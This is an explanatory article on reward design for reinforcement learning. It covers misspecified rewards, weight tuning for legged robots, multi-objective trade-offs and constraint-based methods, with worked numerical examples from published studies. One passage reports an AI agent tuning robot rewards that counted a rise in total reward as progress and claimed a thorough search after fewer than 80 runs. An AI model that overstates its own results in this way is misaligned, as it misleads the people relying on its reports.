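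In a separate test, the researchers checked whether each submitted reward described the task correctly. They calculated the best policy for each reward directly, so any failure could not be due to a poor training algorithm. In the easiest layouts, with food and water close together, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written rewards whose best policies fail in at least some layouts.

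These were mostly students working for an hour on an unfamiliar problem. A robotics team with months to work would catch some of their mistakes, but it would also have a much harder reward to write.

### Judging each state separately

The incorrect rewards came mainly from a habit of judging states one at a time. Of the participants, 83% reasoned roughly that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and should get the highest number, being both is worst and should get the lowest, and the other two states should fall in between. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add these numbers up over time.

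One participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. These rewards rank the states sensibly, but the agent can collect 0.5 per step by standing at the water and drinking. If we assume for simplicity that thirst always returns ten steps after a drink, we can work out when this beats looking for food.

If the food is three steps away, the agent can walk there, eat for seven steps, walk back thirsty and drink. If it is nine steps away, the agent has time for only one bite.

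| Distance to food | Return from one trip | Return from staying at the water for as long |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 1 − 3 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 8.85 | 14 × 0.5 = 7 |
| 9 steps | 9 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 − 9 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 5.55 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 |

The true objective gives 7 and 1 for the trips and 0 for staying, so the agent should always go. Booth and colleagues found the same problem with the reward in the full game. It works when food and water are close, but when food is distant, the best policy under it is to stay hungry at the water. Changing the value for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.5 to 0 fixes the simplified version, because the long trip then earns 0.55 and staying earns nothing.

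People can easily miss this mistake when they design a reward by trial and error. The notebook placed the food and water at random for each new agent and then kept them there, so a participant who trained four agents saw at most four of the twelve layouts. The participant in this example said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water, yet the submitted reward still included one.

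### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox and colleagues found similar problems when they reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the researchers for missing information. All eight teams that described how they designed their reward had tuned it by trial and error until the policy was satisfactory. Only one of the ten papers fully stated the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive. Without these, another team can't reproduce the learning problem for which the reward was tuned.

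One of their checks needs no training at all. The designer takes two drives that anyone would rank the same way and compares their returns. In the 2017 paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA, the car earned 1 per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It lost 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for lying completely across the pavement or the opposite lane. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway, ending up in the wrong lane, gets

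500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501

A parked car gets 0. Of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison, seven scored the crash above staying parked.

A designer who watches trained policies could easily miss this fault, because a completed drive earns 1,003 and a capable learner will optimise for that. The fault matters when the car can't drive safely, for instance in thick fog, and ought to stay parked.

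A stricter check asks how much risk the reward tolerates. In the junction example, let p be the probability of crossing safely. Driving and waiting are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes in nearly one attempt out of six. Knox and colleagues converted such figures into kilometres per collision. The most cautious of the nine rewards would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The exact figures depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, but a gap of this size would survive large errors in them. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

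### When a reward only has to work with one learner

If a team trains a policy once, measures it on the true objective and deploys it without further training, the reward only has to work with the learner in use. Once a robot such as Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's Go1 runs a finished policy, it makes no difference whether another algorithm could have learned from the same reward. Fitting the reward to the learner can even help, since the best reward for a learner with limited abilities may differ from the true objective.

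The reply fails once someone trains on the reward again under other settings. A team may retrain for a heavier payload and switch to a faster algorithm at the same time, as in the G1 example. Even training for longer changes the learner. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the ones they used for tuning, and a short run may end before the policy learns that standing at the water earns more reward. Rewards also pass between teams. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, 15 of the 24 practitioners had started from a reward that someone else had written. Automating the trial and error doesn't solve this if every trial uses the same learner.

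Tuning a reward to one algorithm also biases comparisons in that algorithm's favour. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for imitating human movement, trained a simulated humanoid with three algorithms, using the same reward and settings file for each. The returns were about 1,530 for PPO, 1,260 for SAC and 1,080 for TD3, the algorithm behind FastTD3. The benchmark uses PPO by default partly because of this result, but it doesn't show whether PPO is a better algorithm or a better match for the reward and settings. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends stating the training and evaluation problems separately, and comparing algorithms only on the evaluation problem.

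Booth and colleagues similarly advise designers to define the reward twice. One version captures the true objective and stays the same whatever the learner. The other is designed to help a particular learner, and the team should expect to retune it whenever the learner changes. A team that keeps only the tuned version has no fixed objective to check a retrained policy against.

Designers can also test a reward without a learner. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank example trajectories, rank the same trajectories by their return, and compare the two rankings using Kendall's tau. In a study of 11 practitioners on Hungry Thirsty, participants picked rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they saw this score than when they saw the rewards alone. The score would flag the reward that favours standing at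 the water only if the examples included a layout where the food is far away. It also doesn't show whether a given learner can learn from the reward, so a training run is still necessary.

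## Why reward weights are hard to set by hand

Even with the learner fixed and a sensible list of reward components, a designer still has to choose the weight that multiplies each one. A weight's effect depends on the units of its component, what the robot is doing at the time, which behaviours its body allows, and all the other weights, so the most important component does not necessarily need the largest weight.

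### Units and scale

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's reward for the Go1 gives gait a weight of 10 and foot force a weight of −0.00002, which is 500,000 times smaller in magnitude. The gait component measures how well the legs keep time with each other. The foot-force component is the sum of the squared forces on the feet, with force measured in newtons. The table combines these weights with made-up but plausible readings for a robot of about 12 kilograms.

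| Situation | Weight | Component's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs keep good time | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Two feet carry 60 newtons each | −0.00002 | 7,200 | −0.14 |
| One foot lands hard, at 500 newtons | −0.00002 | 250,000 | −5 |
| No joint is at its position limit | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| One joint is at its position limit | −100 | 1 | −100 |

The term with the smallest weight can therefore subtract 5 points from the reward in one step, as much as perfect tracking of the commanded forward speed can add. The term with the largest weight contributes nothing while the joints stay within their limits. If the simulator measured force in kilonewtons, the designer would have to write −20 instead of −0.00002 to get the same behaviour.

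Squaring a component also changes its weight. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz multiply the size of the joint acceleration by 0.0002. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) multiply its square by 0.00000025 for their four-legged robots. The two penalties are equal, at 0.16, when the acceleration is 800 radians per second squared. The squared penalty is ten times smaller than the other at 80 radians per second squared and ten times larger at 8,000.

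A component's effect also depends on how often it applies. For the G1 humanoid, Sabatini and colleagues subtract 200 when the robot falls and give at most 1 per step for tracking the forward and sideways speed. A fall happens once per episode, so the penalty cancels the reward from 200 steps, or four seconds, of perfect tracking.

Designers can avoid some of these choices by combining components that share a physical unit. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) replaced separate penalties on torque, joint velocity and joint acceleration with a single penalty on the power the motors waste, which they found easier to tune. They calculated the losses to heat and friction with an earlier motor model by Fadini and colleagues. With that model's figures, a joint that delivers 1 newton-metre at 5 radians per second loses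 about 0.23 watts to heat and 0.24 watts to friction. The motor's physics determines the relative weight of torque and speed, so the designer only has to choose the weight on power loss.

Published weights vary a lot, even for the same robot. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) lists rewards for eight quadrupeds. For the Go1, it gives speed tracking a weight of 1.5, as do Sabatini and colleagues, but it gives the time each foot spends in the air a weight of 0.25, while they use 0.01. For ANYmal-D, it penalises tilting with a weight of −5, and Sabatini and colleagues have no such penalty. Terrain may explain part of this, since Sabatini and colleagues trained on rough ground, where a robot often has to tilt. A weight copied from a published table may therefore not suit a robot trained on different terrain or with different values for the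 other weights.

Total reward is a poor measure of how well a robot walks because it also depends on the size of the reward weights. With the rewards used in *Morphology-Conditioned World Model*, Boston Dynamics' Spot earns about 350 per episode and ANYmal-D about 25, mostly because Spot's weights are larger. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it can still affect training. When the researchers trained one model on all the robots, they had to rescale each robot's rewards so that robots with large rewards didn't dominate.

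Changing reward weights can mislead a designer, because the total reward can rise while the robot performs worse. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), an AI agent tuned the reward for a four-legged robot over more than 70 training runs. When the agent raised the weights on speed tracking from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4, the total reward rose from 153 to 174, but the error in the robot's speed also rose, from 0.263 to 0.282. Both weights grew by a factor of 8/7, and 153 multiplied by 8/7 is about 175, so the larger weights can explain the whole increase in reward.

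### The same weights on rough ground

Dividing each reward component by its typical size does not reliably remove the problem of scale, because the typical size depends on where the robot is and what it is doing.

What matters when the learner compares two behaviours is the difference between them. If behaviour A scores aᵢ on component i and behaviour B scores bᵢ, then the reward favours A when

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0

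If a reward component has the same value for two behaviours, it doesn't affect the choice between them, however large its weight. A component's influence can also grow while its weight stays fixed, if the difference between its values for the two behaviours grows.

Suppose a robot has to walk at 1 metre per second. It earns exp(−(speed error)²/0.25) for tracking this speed and loses 0.0002 times its squared joint acceleration. To keep the arithmetic easy, this example uses much smaller squared accelerations and a larger weight on them than a real robot would have. On flat ground the robot walks at about 0.84 metres per second with a squared acceleration of 500. On rough ground it keeps the same speed, but its squared acceleration rises to 5,000 because its feet catch on stones and its legs must correct quickly.

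| Behaviour | Tracking | Penalty | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Walking on rough ground | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Standing still on either | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 |

With the same weights, walking earns far more reward than standing still on flat ground, but less on rough ground. A policy trained only on flat ground might keep walking when it reached rough ground, because it no longer uses the reward after training. But if the designer trained it further on rough ground with the same reward to improve its footing, the policy would learn to stop.

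Lowering the penalty's weight enough to keep the robot walking on rough ground makes it walk jerkily on flat ground. Walking on rough ground earns more than standing still only if the weight is below about 0.000176. But the penalty is there to keep the robot's movements smooth. Suppose the robot also has a jerky gait on flat ground, which earns 0.995 for tracking and has a squared acceleration of 1,000. With the original weight of 0.0002, the jerky gait earns 0.795, just less than the smooth gait's 0.8, but with any weight below 0.00019 it earns more. No single weight avoids both problems, so the designer would have to change the component, for instance by penalising acceleration less where the ground is rough.

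If the reward function penalises the robot on every step, even for standing still, the robot's best option might be to fall over at once, because a fall ends the episode and stops the penalties. A common remedy is to give the robot a fixed reward for each step it stays upright. This adds the same amount to walking and standing, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but it makes both more attractive than falling.

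Khandelwal and Gupta report a run that fits this pattern. With strong penalties on body height, tilt and contact forces, the robot ended every episode by falling onto its body, and the mean reward was −0.85. They don't show that the robot fell to escape the penalties, and it might just have failed to learn to stand.

Penalties can also affect the timing of a robot's movements. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a walking robot had to be at a target by the end of the episode and received its main reward only then. Walking incurred larger penalties than standing, so the policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run. Discounting would encourage this, since it gives later penalties less weight.

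This reward had an advantage over speed tracking, though. A robot that must hold a set speed has to trade tracking against the penalties at every step, whereas one that only has to arrive on time can slow down over difficult ground without losing anything on the main task. In the stones example, it could walk at half the speed with much gentler corrections. Replacing a component with one that conflicts less with the others can therefore help more than adjusting its weight.

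### Gaits that no weights select

In the cases so far, each environment had some set of weights that produced the behaviour the designer wanted, but for some trade-offs no such weights exist, even for a single environment.

Suppose a delivery robot has three gaits. Bounding is fast and loud, creeping is slow and silent, and trotting is moderate in both speed and noise. The reward has one component for speed and one for quietness, and the designer wants the robot to trot.

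| Gait | Speed | Quietness | Total with weights 0.51 and 0.49 | Total with weights 0.49 and 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 10 | 0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Creep | 0 | 10 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Trot | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, bounding earns 10w₁, creeping earns 10w₂ and trotting earns 4(w₁ + w₂). The better of bounding and creeping earns at least their average, 5(w₁ + w₂), so trotting loses whatever weights the designer chooses, unless both are zero and all three tie.

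The robot's behaviour also changes abruptly. As the designer shifts weight from speed to quietness, the robot keeps bounding until the weights are equal, then switches to creeping. A designer who sees only these two gaits might keep searching for an intermediate weight that makes the robot trot, even though none exists.

If trotting scored 6 on both components instead of 4, it would have the highest weighted sum whenever both weights were between 0.4 and 0.6. Whether any weights select a compromise depends on how it compares with a mixture of the extremes, which varies with the robot's body and the ground. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example from mining. An owner may prefer a site with two minerals to sites with only one, but if the mixed site is poorer overall, no weighted sum will select it.

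A good reply is that the robot could toss a coin before each trip and either bound or creep. Its average score would then be (5, 5), which is better than trotting on both components. Once policies may randomise, the set of average scores they can reach is convex, meaning that any point between two reachable points is also reachable. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to argue that linear weights can recover every point on the outer edge of that set. On this view, it was correct to reject trotting, because a better option existed.

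The reply is correct about averages, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that, with equal weights, bounding on every trip, creeping on every trip and choosing between them by coin toss all earn 5. The even mixture only ties for best, so a learner may well settle on bounding alone.

The other weakness is that a coin toss gives a compromise only on average over many trips. If the robot carries medicines through a hospital ward at night, half its trips wake the patients and the other half are late. Switching gaits every few seconds would still wake the patients, and the robot may stumble as it switches. A designer who needs every trip to be fairly fast and fairly quiet needs one steady gait. The *Survey* similarly notes that tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

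The designer can get the robot to trot by changing the components so that neither can go above 4. Bounding then scores (4, 0), creeping scores (0, 4) and trotting still scores (4, 4). With equal weights of 0.5, trotting earns 4, while bounding, creeping and a coin toss between those two each earn 2. The cap works because it stops extra speed beyond a certain point from making up for noise, which the weights couldn't do.

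Another option is to judge a policy mainly by its largest shortfall from an ideal score. Measured from (10, 10), trotting falls short by 6 at most, while bounding and creeping each fall short by 10. But this measure applies to the totals for a whole episode and can't be split into rewards for single steps. The *Survey* gives the example of a robot that earns (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next, when the ideal total is (3, 3). Together the two steps reach the ideal, but each looks bad when judged alone. Standard training algorithms require the return to be a sum of step rewards, so they can't optimise this measure directly.

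*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested weighted sums on small, discrete problems with known trade-offs. A learner trained with 11 different settings of the weights still missed solutions where the trade-off curve bends inward. A learner that kept track of several trade-offs at once found most of these solutions. The results confirm the mathematics, but problems this simple don't show how often the trade-off curve for a real robot's gaits bends inward.

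### Components that pull against each other

The three-gait example compares finished behaviours. Components can also interfere with each other while the policy is still learning.

The learner improves a policy by changing its network's parameters in small steps. Each reward component has a gradient, the direction of change that would raise that component fastest. The learner adds the weighted gradients and moves in the combined direction. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, because a small step along one then lowers the other component.

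Take a policy with only two parameters. Suppose the gradient for speed is (2, 1) and the gradient for saving torque is (−1, 1). If speed has a weight of 1 and torque a weight of w, the learner moves in the direction (2 − w, 1 + w). For a small step, the changes are proportional to

speed: 2(2 − w) + (1 + w) = 5 − w

torque saving: −(2 − w) + (1 + w) = 2w − 1

Both components improve if w is between 0.5 and 5. Above 5, the robot saves torque by getting slower, and below 0.5 it gets faster by using more torque. The gradients change as the policy changes, so a weight that lets both components improve early in training may not do so later. This is one reason to adjust weights automatically during training.

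*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) measures these conflicts in 13 Isaac Lab tasks. It also modifies PPO to calculate a separate gradient for each reward component. When a penalty's gradient conflicts with a task component's, the modified PPO removes the conflicting part of the penalty's gradient before adding the gradients together.

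| Robot and task | Average number of conflicting pairs | Change in total reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Go2 quadruped, walking on rough ground | 0.45 | −1.4% |
| G1 humanoid, walking on rough ground | 3.23 | +3.5% |
| Digit humanoid, walking while moving its arms to targets | 30.71 | +34.2% |

Across the 13 tasks, the change helped more where there was more conflict (rank correlation 0.74). This suggests that conflicts hold training back, and that they matter much more for humanoids than for a quadruped. But the researchers measured success by the same weighted sum they trained on, in the same environments. A higher total shows that training optimised the reward better, but the designer still has to decide whether the weights were right.

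The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of components. Nine components form 36 pairs, and twenty form 190.

Interactions also make it hard to tell whether a particular weight is good. Khandelwal and Gupta set the weights on body height and tilt to −10 in the run where the robot always fell, and also in one of their best runs. The failed run had a much stronger penalty on contact forces, and it came before they raised the tracking weights and made other changes. Someone who had tried −10 only in the failed run would have ruled it out.

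*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found something similar by varying one reward weight at a time for a simulated human arm. In a task where the arm had to press the right button, a large bonus for success did not lower the success rate when the reward had no penalty for effort, although a very large bonus could slow learning. In another task, a bonus weight of 8 gave worse results than no bonus at all. The effect of changing the weight on distance to the target depended on the formula used for effort. Lowering the weight on effort didn't reliably make the arm faster, and very low weights sometimes left it stuck with poor movements.

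### Too many combinations to try

If the weights interact, the only sure way to find the best combination is to try every one. With n weights and k candidate values for each, there are kⁿ combinations, and each needs at least one training run.

The Go1 reward of Affonso and colleagues has nine components. Only the ratios between their weights affect which policy is best, so the designer can fix one weight and tune the other eight. Trying five values for each of those eight gives 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At three hours per run, the time Dowdy and Chagas Vaz needed on one graphics card, testing them all would take about 134 years. Their reward has 19 components, so the same search would cover 5¹⁸, or nearly four trillion, combinations.

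Designers usually change one weight at a time rather than testing every combination. For eight weights with five values each, this takes about 40 runs, or five days. It works well if the best value for each weight doesn't depend much on the others. Otherwise, the designer may stop at a set of weights that no single change improves, even though changing two together would.

Khandelwal and Gupta's project shows that this approach is useful but covers little of the search space. The agent found that a gait weight of 0.5 gave a lower speed error than larger or smaller values, and that penalties on height and tilt helped up to −10 but were destructive at −12. It then combined the best values, and the speed error fell from 0.29 to 0.263 over several rounds. The values Khandelwal and Gupta list for gait, stability, tracking, variation in air time and contact force allow 7 × 4 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 1,008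 combinations. They ran fewer than 80 experiments, some of which tested other things or crashed, yet they conclude that they searched the space thoroughly.

Chance also makes it hard to compare combinations of weights. Several repeats of the best run on different graphics cards gave the same reward and the same error, to every reported digit. This suggests that the repeats used the same random starting point, so they don't show how much the error varies between starting points. A difference such as 0.263 against 0.272 could be luck. To rule that out, a designer has to train each combination several times, which again multiplies the number of training runs.

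### Eleven practitioners tune eight weights

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested how well experienced people set weights by hand, and whether a simple score would help them. The 11 participants all used reinforcement learning in their work and had a master's degree or a doctorate. They had to choose eight weights for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft should touch down between two flags. The reward components were fixed and had very different scales, so equal weights didn't work.

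Participants saw 15 pairs of video clips and were told which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new return for every clip. Six of them also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, the score that Muslimani and colleagues had tried out on Hungry Thirsty. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs on which the reward matches the expert's preference minus the number on which it doesn't, divided by the total number of pairs. A reward that matches the expert's preference on 12 of the 15 pairs scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

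Nobody trained a policy during the session. Afterwards, the researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward, with five random starting points, and tested them on 125 landings.

| | Returns only (5 people) | Returns and score (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in reaching the landing pad | 20% | 63% |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 50 | 44 |

The people with the score also reported about 30% less mental workload. The score gave them no extra information about the expert's preferences, since anyone could have worked it out from the returns, so having a single number to improve seems to have been enough to help.

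The groups were very small, however. The average of 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which with five people is possible only if one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Results in the other group also varied widely. The study is therefore better evidence that the task is hard than of how much the score helps. After dozens of adjustments, four out of five qualified people had weights that almost never produced a successful landing, on a problem much simpler than making a robot walk.

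A training run after each adjustment would have given them more information. The researchers left this out because it would have taken too long, and a robotics team would face the same delay. They also tested the rewards only in the standard version of Lunar Lander, so the study doesn't show whether weights that agree with an expert work better when conditions change.

### The case for fewer terms

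If each extra term makes the weights harder to set, a designer can use fewer terms. Seo and colleagues argue for this in their work on training humanoids in 15 minutes. The usual humanoid reward has 20 or more terms, including detailed posture rules, penalties on joint positions, limits on where the feet may go, and terms that prescribe how the robot should move. Seo and colleagues instead added a term only when the robot needed it.

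Their walking reward keeps the terms for tracking forward, sideways and turning speed. Other terms guide the height of the swinging foot, keep the feet parallel and uncrossed, and keep the torso upright. The reward also penalises straying far from a default pose and changing actions abruptly, and it gives a fixed reward for staying up. It has no separate penalties on torque or joint acceleration, so the problem with acceleration on stones couldn't arise in the same form. However, a robot that has to correct its steps quickly would still be penalised for abrupt changes in action.

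Going from 20 terms to nine cuts the number of weight combinations by a factor of 5¹¹, or about 49 million, if one weight is fixed and each of the others can take five values. The short training time helped just as much in practice, because the team could try a new set of weights every 15 minutes.

Other design choices replace some of the missing reward terms. An episode ends if any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground, which replaces a contact penalty. The researchers also add mirrored copies of the robot's experience to the training data, which encourages a symmetrical walk without a symmetry reward. Researchers still have to make these choices, though there are no weights to balance.

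Seo and colleagues tested the reward under fairly hard conditions. In simulation, the G1 and the Booster T1, another humanoid, walked on rough terrain with randomised friction and mass and delayed actions. In the hardest setting, the simulator pushed them every one to three seconds. Training included the terrain and the pushes, so these results don't show how the policies cope with conditions outside the training range. The team then ran policies on both physical robots, but gives no success rates for them.

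They also didn't train the same robots on a 20-term reward for comparison. Their results show that a humanoid can learn to walk with fewer than ten reward terms, but not that the shorter reward generalises better or that the omitted terms were harmful. The faster algorithms and careful settings may explain much of the success.

Sabatini and colleagues are more critical of the recipe, which they describe as relying on "task-specific reward engineering". They kept the existing Isaac Lab rewards unchanged and adapted the learning algorithm instead, so that one version of SAC matched PPO on seven robots. Their reward for the G1 has 18 weights, although three of these, for torque at the knee, hip and ankle, have the same value and could be merged into one. Even with this many weights, they found that a high reward on the G1 didn't always come with natural movement, and they suggest that the reward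 may need revising.

Leaving out a reward term is the same as setting its weight to zero, which can be the wrong value. If a robot's motors overheat, for example, its reward needs a term that depends on torque or power. But starting with few terms makes it easier to see what a new one does, because it has fewer others to interact with.

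## Setting the weights during policy training

Several methods keep the designer's list of reward components but set their weights during training, so the weights can change as the policy improves. In most of these methods, instead of choosing every weight beforehand, the designer sets a limit, such as a maximum power or tilt.

### A limit in place of a penalty

Suppose a walking robot earns reward for speed and pays a penalty for every watt its motors use. The designer may have no idea how much speed a watt is worth, but may know that the battery can supply 100 watts on average. The problem is then to

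maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the policy's expected task reward, J_C is its average power and d is 100 watts. The usual way to solve this is to combine the two in a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

If λ is fixed, λd is a constant, so maximising L is the same as training with a power penalty of weight λ. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, and the training process adjusts it after each change to the policy:

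λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η controls how fast the weight λ changes. The weight rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the weight from going negative, which would reward the robot for using power. With η = 0.001 and λ starting at 0, three updates might go as follows.

| Update | Power used by the current policy | Change in λ | New λ |
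|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 watts | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 120 watts | +0.02 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 90 watts | −0.01 | 0.06 |

The penalty on power starts with a weight of zero, so the policy uses a lot of power. After two updates the weight is 0.07 per watt, the policy's power use drops below the 100-watt limit, and the weight comes down a little. If the designer then adds a payload to the simulated robot and its power use rises to 130 watts, the next update raises the weight to 0.09. If a policy would stay under 100 watts without the penalty, the weight falls to zero.

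The weight adapts only during training. A finished policy doesn't use λ, so nothing changes if the robot picks up a payload after deployment.

*ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall, with one limit on energy and another on the difference between the movements of the left and right legs. For walking at 0.1 metres per second, the energy limit was 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts. The researchers also trained BRUCE with an ordinary energy penalty at a range of fixed weights. Low weights did not save energy, and high weights made the robot fall. On average over ten training runs, the robot trained with multipliers met the energy limit and stayed up for almost the whole episode.

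Much of the improvement may come from having a limit at all, rather than from adapting the weight. In the same comparison, a method that used a fixed weight of 1 and penalised only the part of the cost above the limit also met both limits, although it took longer.

The policy also walked in two simulators not used for training and on the physical robot, where it used less than half the energy of the policy trained with a fixed penalty. These tests changed the physics but didn't include heavier loads or rougher ground.

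### The same limits on a different robot

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, reduced the reward for a walking robot to three components: tracking the commanded velocity, using less torque and acting smoothly. They turned everything else into 11 limits, including limits on joint angles, foot slip, body contact with the ground and gait timing.

They used a logarithmic barrier instead of multipliers. If C_k is the k-th cost and d_k its limit, training maximises

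J_R + (1/t) Σ log(d_k − C_k)

The logarithm drops steeply as a cost C_k approaches its limit d_k. The size of its slope, 1/(t(d_k − C_k)), acts as the weight on that cost. With t = 100, the researchers' setting, the weight is 0.1 when the cost is 0.1 below the limit and 10 when it is 0.001 below. The weight depends only on the current margin, whereas a multiplier builds up over many updates. The logarithm is undefined when a cost exceeds its limit, and an untrained policy breaks most of the limits. The algorithm therefore temporarily moves each broken limit to just above the current cost and tightens it as the policy improves.

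The researchers developed the settings for Raibo, a four-legged robot, then reused them to train a new policy for ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. For comparison, they trained another ANYmal C policy with a twelve-component reward that they had carefully tuned for Raibo. In both cases they changed only the torque weight, which they scaled by the robot's mass. Trained with limits, ANYmal C followed velocity commands about as well as Raibo did, but with the twelve-component reward it followed them poorly and held its legs in odd positions, because the penalty for leaving the normal posture was too small for the new robot.

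This experiment tests whether a reward still works when reused to train a robot with a different body, which few studies do. The transfer was imperfect. When the researchers switched to a steeper formula for tracking, the average error was 0.367 on Raibo and 0.547 on ANYmal C, although errors varied widely on both. They also had to change some limits for robots of other sizes. For example, raising the feet 7 centimetres is reasonable for ANYmal C but too much for the small Mini-cheetah.

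Kim and colleagues also compared how much work limits and penalties take. Starting from a simple reward, they wanted to stop a robot from hitting the ground with its body, slipping and using the wrong gait. This took three rounds of training with limits and nine with penalties, whose weights they changed by factors of 10 or 100 at a time. In the last round with penalties, fixing the gait made the slipping slightly worse. This is a single example from the method's developers, so it illustrates the advantage but doesn't measure it.

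Raibo and Mini-cheetah walked outdoors over soft ground, loosely piled planks and a moving cart. The simulated terrain contained only hills, steps and stairs, so these conditions were new to the policies. The researchers did not test a robot trained on the twelve-component reward on the same routes, so the limits may not explain the success.

### Limits that apply at every step

A limit on an average has the same weakness as a weighted sum. In the earlier delivery robot example, bounding scored 10 for speed and 0 for quietness, creeping scored 0 and 10, and trotting scored 4 on both. Suppose the designer asks for the highest speed with an average quietness of at least 4. With a multiplier λ on the quietness limit, the Lagrangian is 10 − 4λ for bounding, 6λ for creeping and 4 for trotting. Bounding is best when λ is below 1 and creeping is best when it is above 1, so trotting is never best.

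The multiplier λ also never settles. It rises while the robot bounds, because bounding misses the limit by 4, and falls while the robot creeps, because creeping beats the limit by 6. Training therefore swings between the two gaits and spends about 60% of its updates on bounding. Quietness averages exactly 4 over all these updates, which meets the limit, but the policy the designer saves at the end is either loud or very slow.

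A limit that applies at every step can make the robot trot. In Constraints as Terminations, a method from Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, breaking a limit cancels a fraction δ of the reward from that step onwards. Suppose δ is 0.25 whenever the robot bounds, the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot earns its gait's speed score at every step. Bounding then earns

10 × 0.75 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.75) ≈ 29

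in total, while trotting earns 4 / (1 − 0.99) = 400.

The fraction adapts during training. It equals a maximum value times the size of the violation, divided by a running average of the largest recent violations. For Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, the torque limit was 3 newton-metres. A torque of 4.5 exceeds that limit by 1.5, so the fraction is half its maximum when the worst recent violations are around 3 newton-metres, and reaches its maximum once they have shrunk to 1.5. For most limits, the maximum itself rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set it to 1 for every limit from the start, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit, so it never received any reward.

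They tested the policies on a physical Solo-12, using stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. Across 160 attempts, the robot succeeded 79% of the time and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. The policies had already trained on difficult terrain in simulation, so this mainly tested whether they transferred to the real robot.

Some limits, such as keeping the body level, were meant to make the walk look natural and applied only on flat ground. When the researchers enforced them everywhere, success fell to 34%, because a robot has to tilt to climb. The designer has to make the limit depend on the terrain, as with the acceleration penalty in the earlier example of walking over stones. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) also limits how often violations happen, for Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on point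 feet.

In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) extended the method to the Unitree G1 humanoid. They set separate limits for the upper and lower body because the legs must react quickly while the arms should move smoothly. For example, the limit on joint acceleration was 20 radians per second squared for the arms and 600 for the legs. They also started cancelling reward once a quantity reached 70% of its limit, so that the policy would learn to keep a margin.

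In simulation on flat ground, a policy trained with ordinary smoothness penalties tracked speed as well as the policy trained with limits, and it too rarely broke those limits. The difference was larger on the physical robot, where training with limits cut the acceleration of the upper-body joints by more than half. The researchers then attached a 1.2-kilogram weight to the robot's right hand, which they had not done in training. The policy trained with limits completed every run on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes. With the penalty-based policy, an operator had to step in to keep the robot stable.

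This is good evidence that the policy copes with changed dynamics, though Panchal and colleagues don't report how many times the operator stepped in. Whether using limits rather than penalties made the difference is less clear. When they used Constraints as Terminations with the loose leg limits applied to the whole body, the policy shook the robot's head more than the penalty-based one did on most terrains. Treating the arms and legs separately may therefore have mattered most, and a designer could also do that with penalties.

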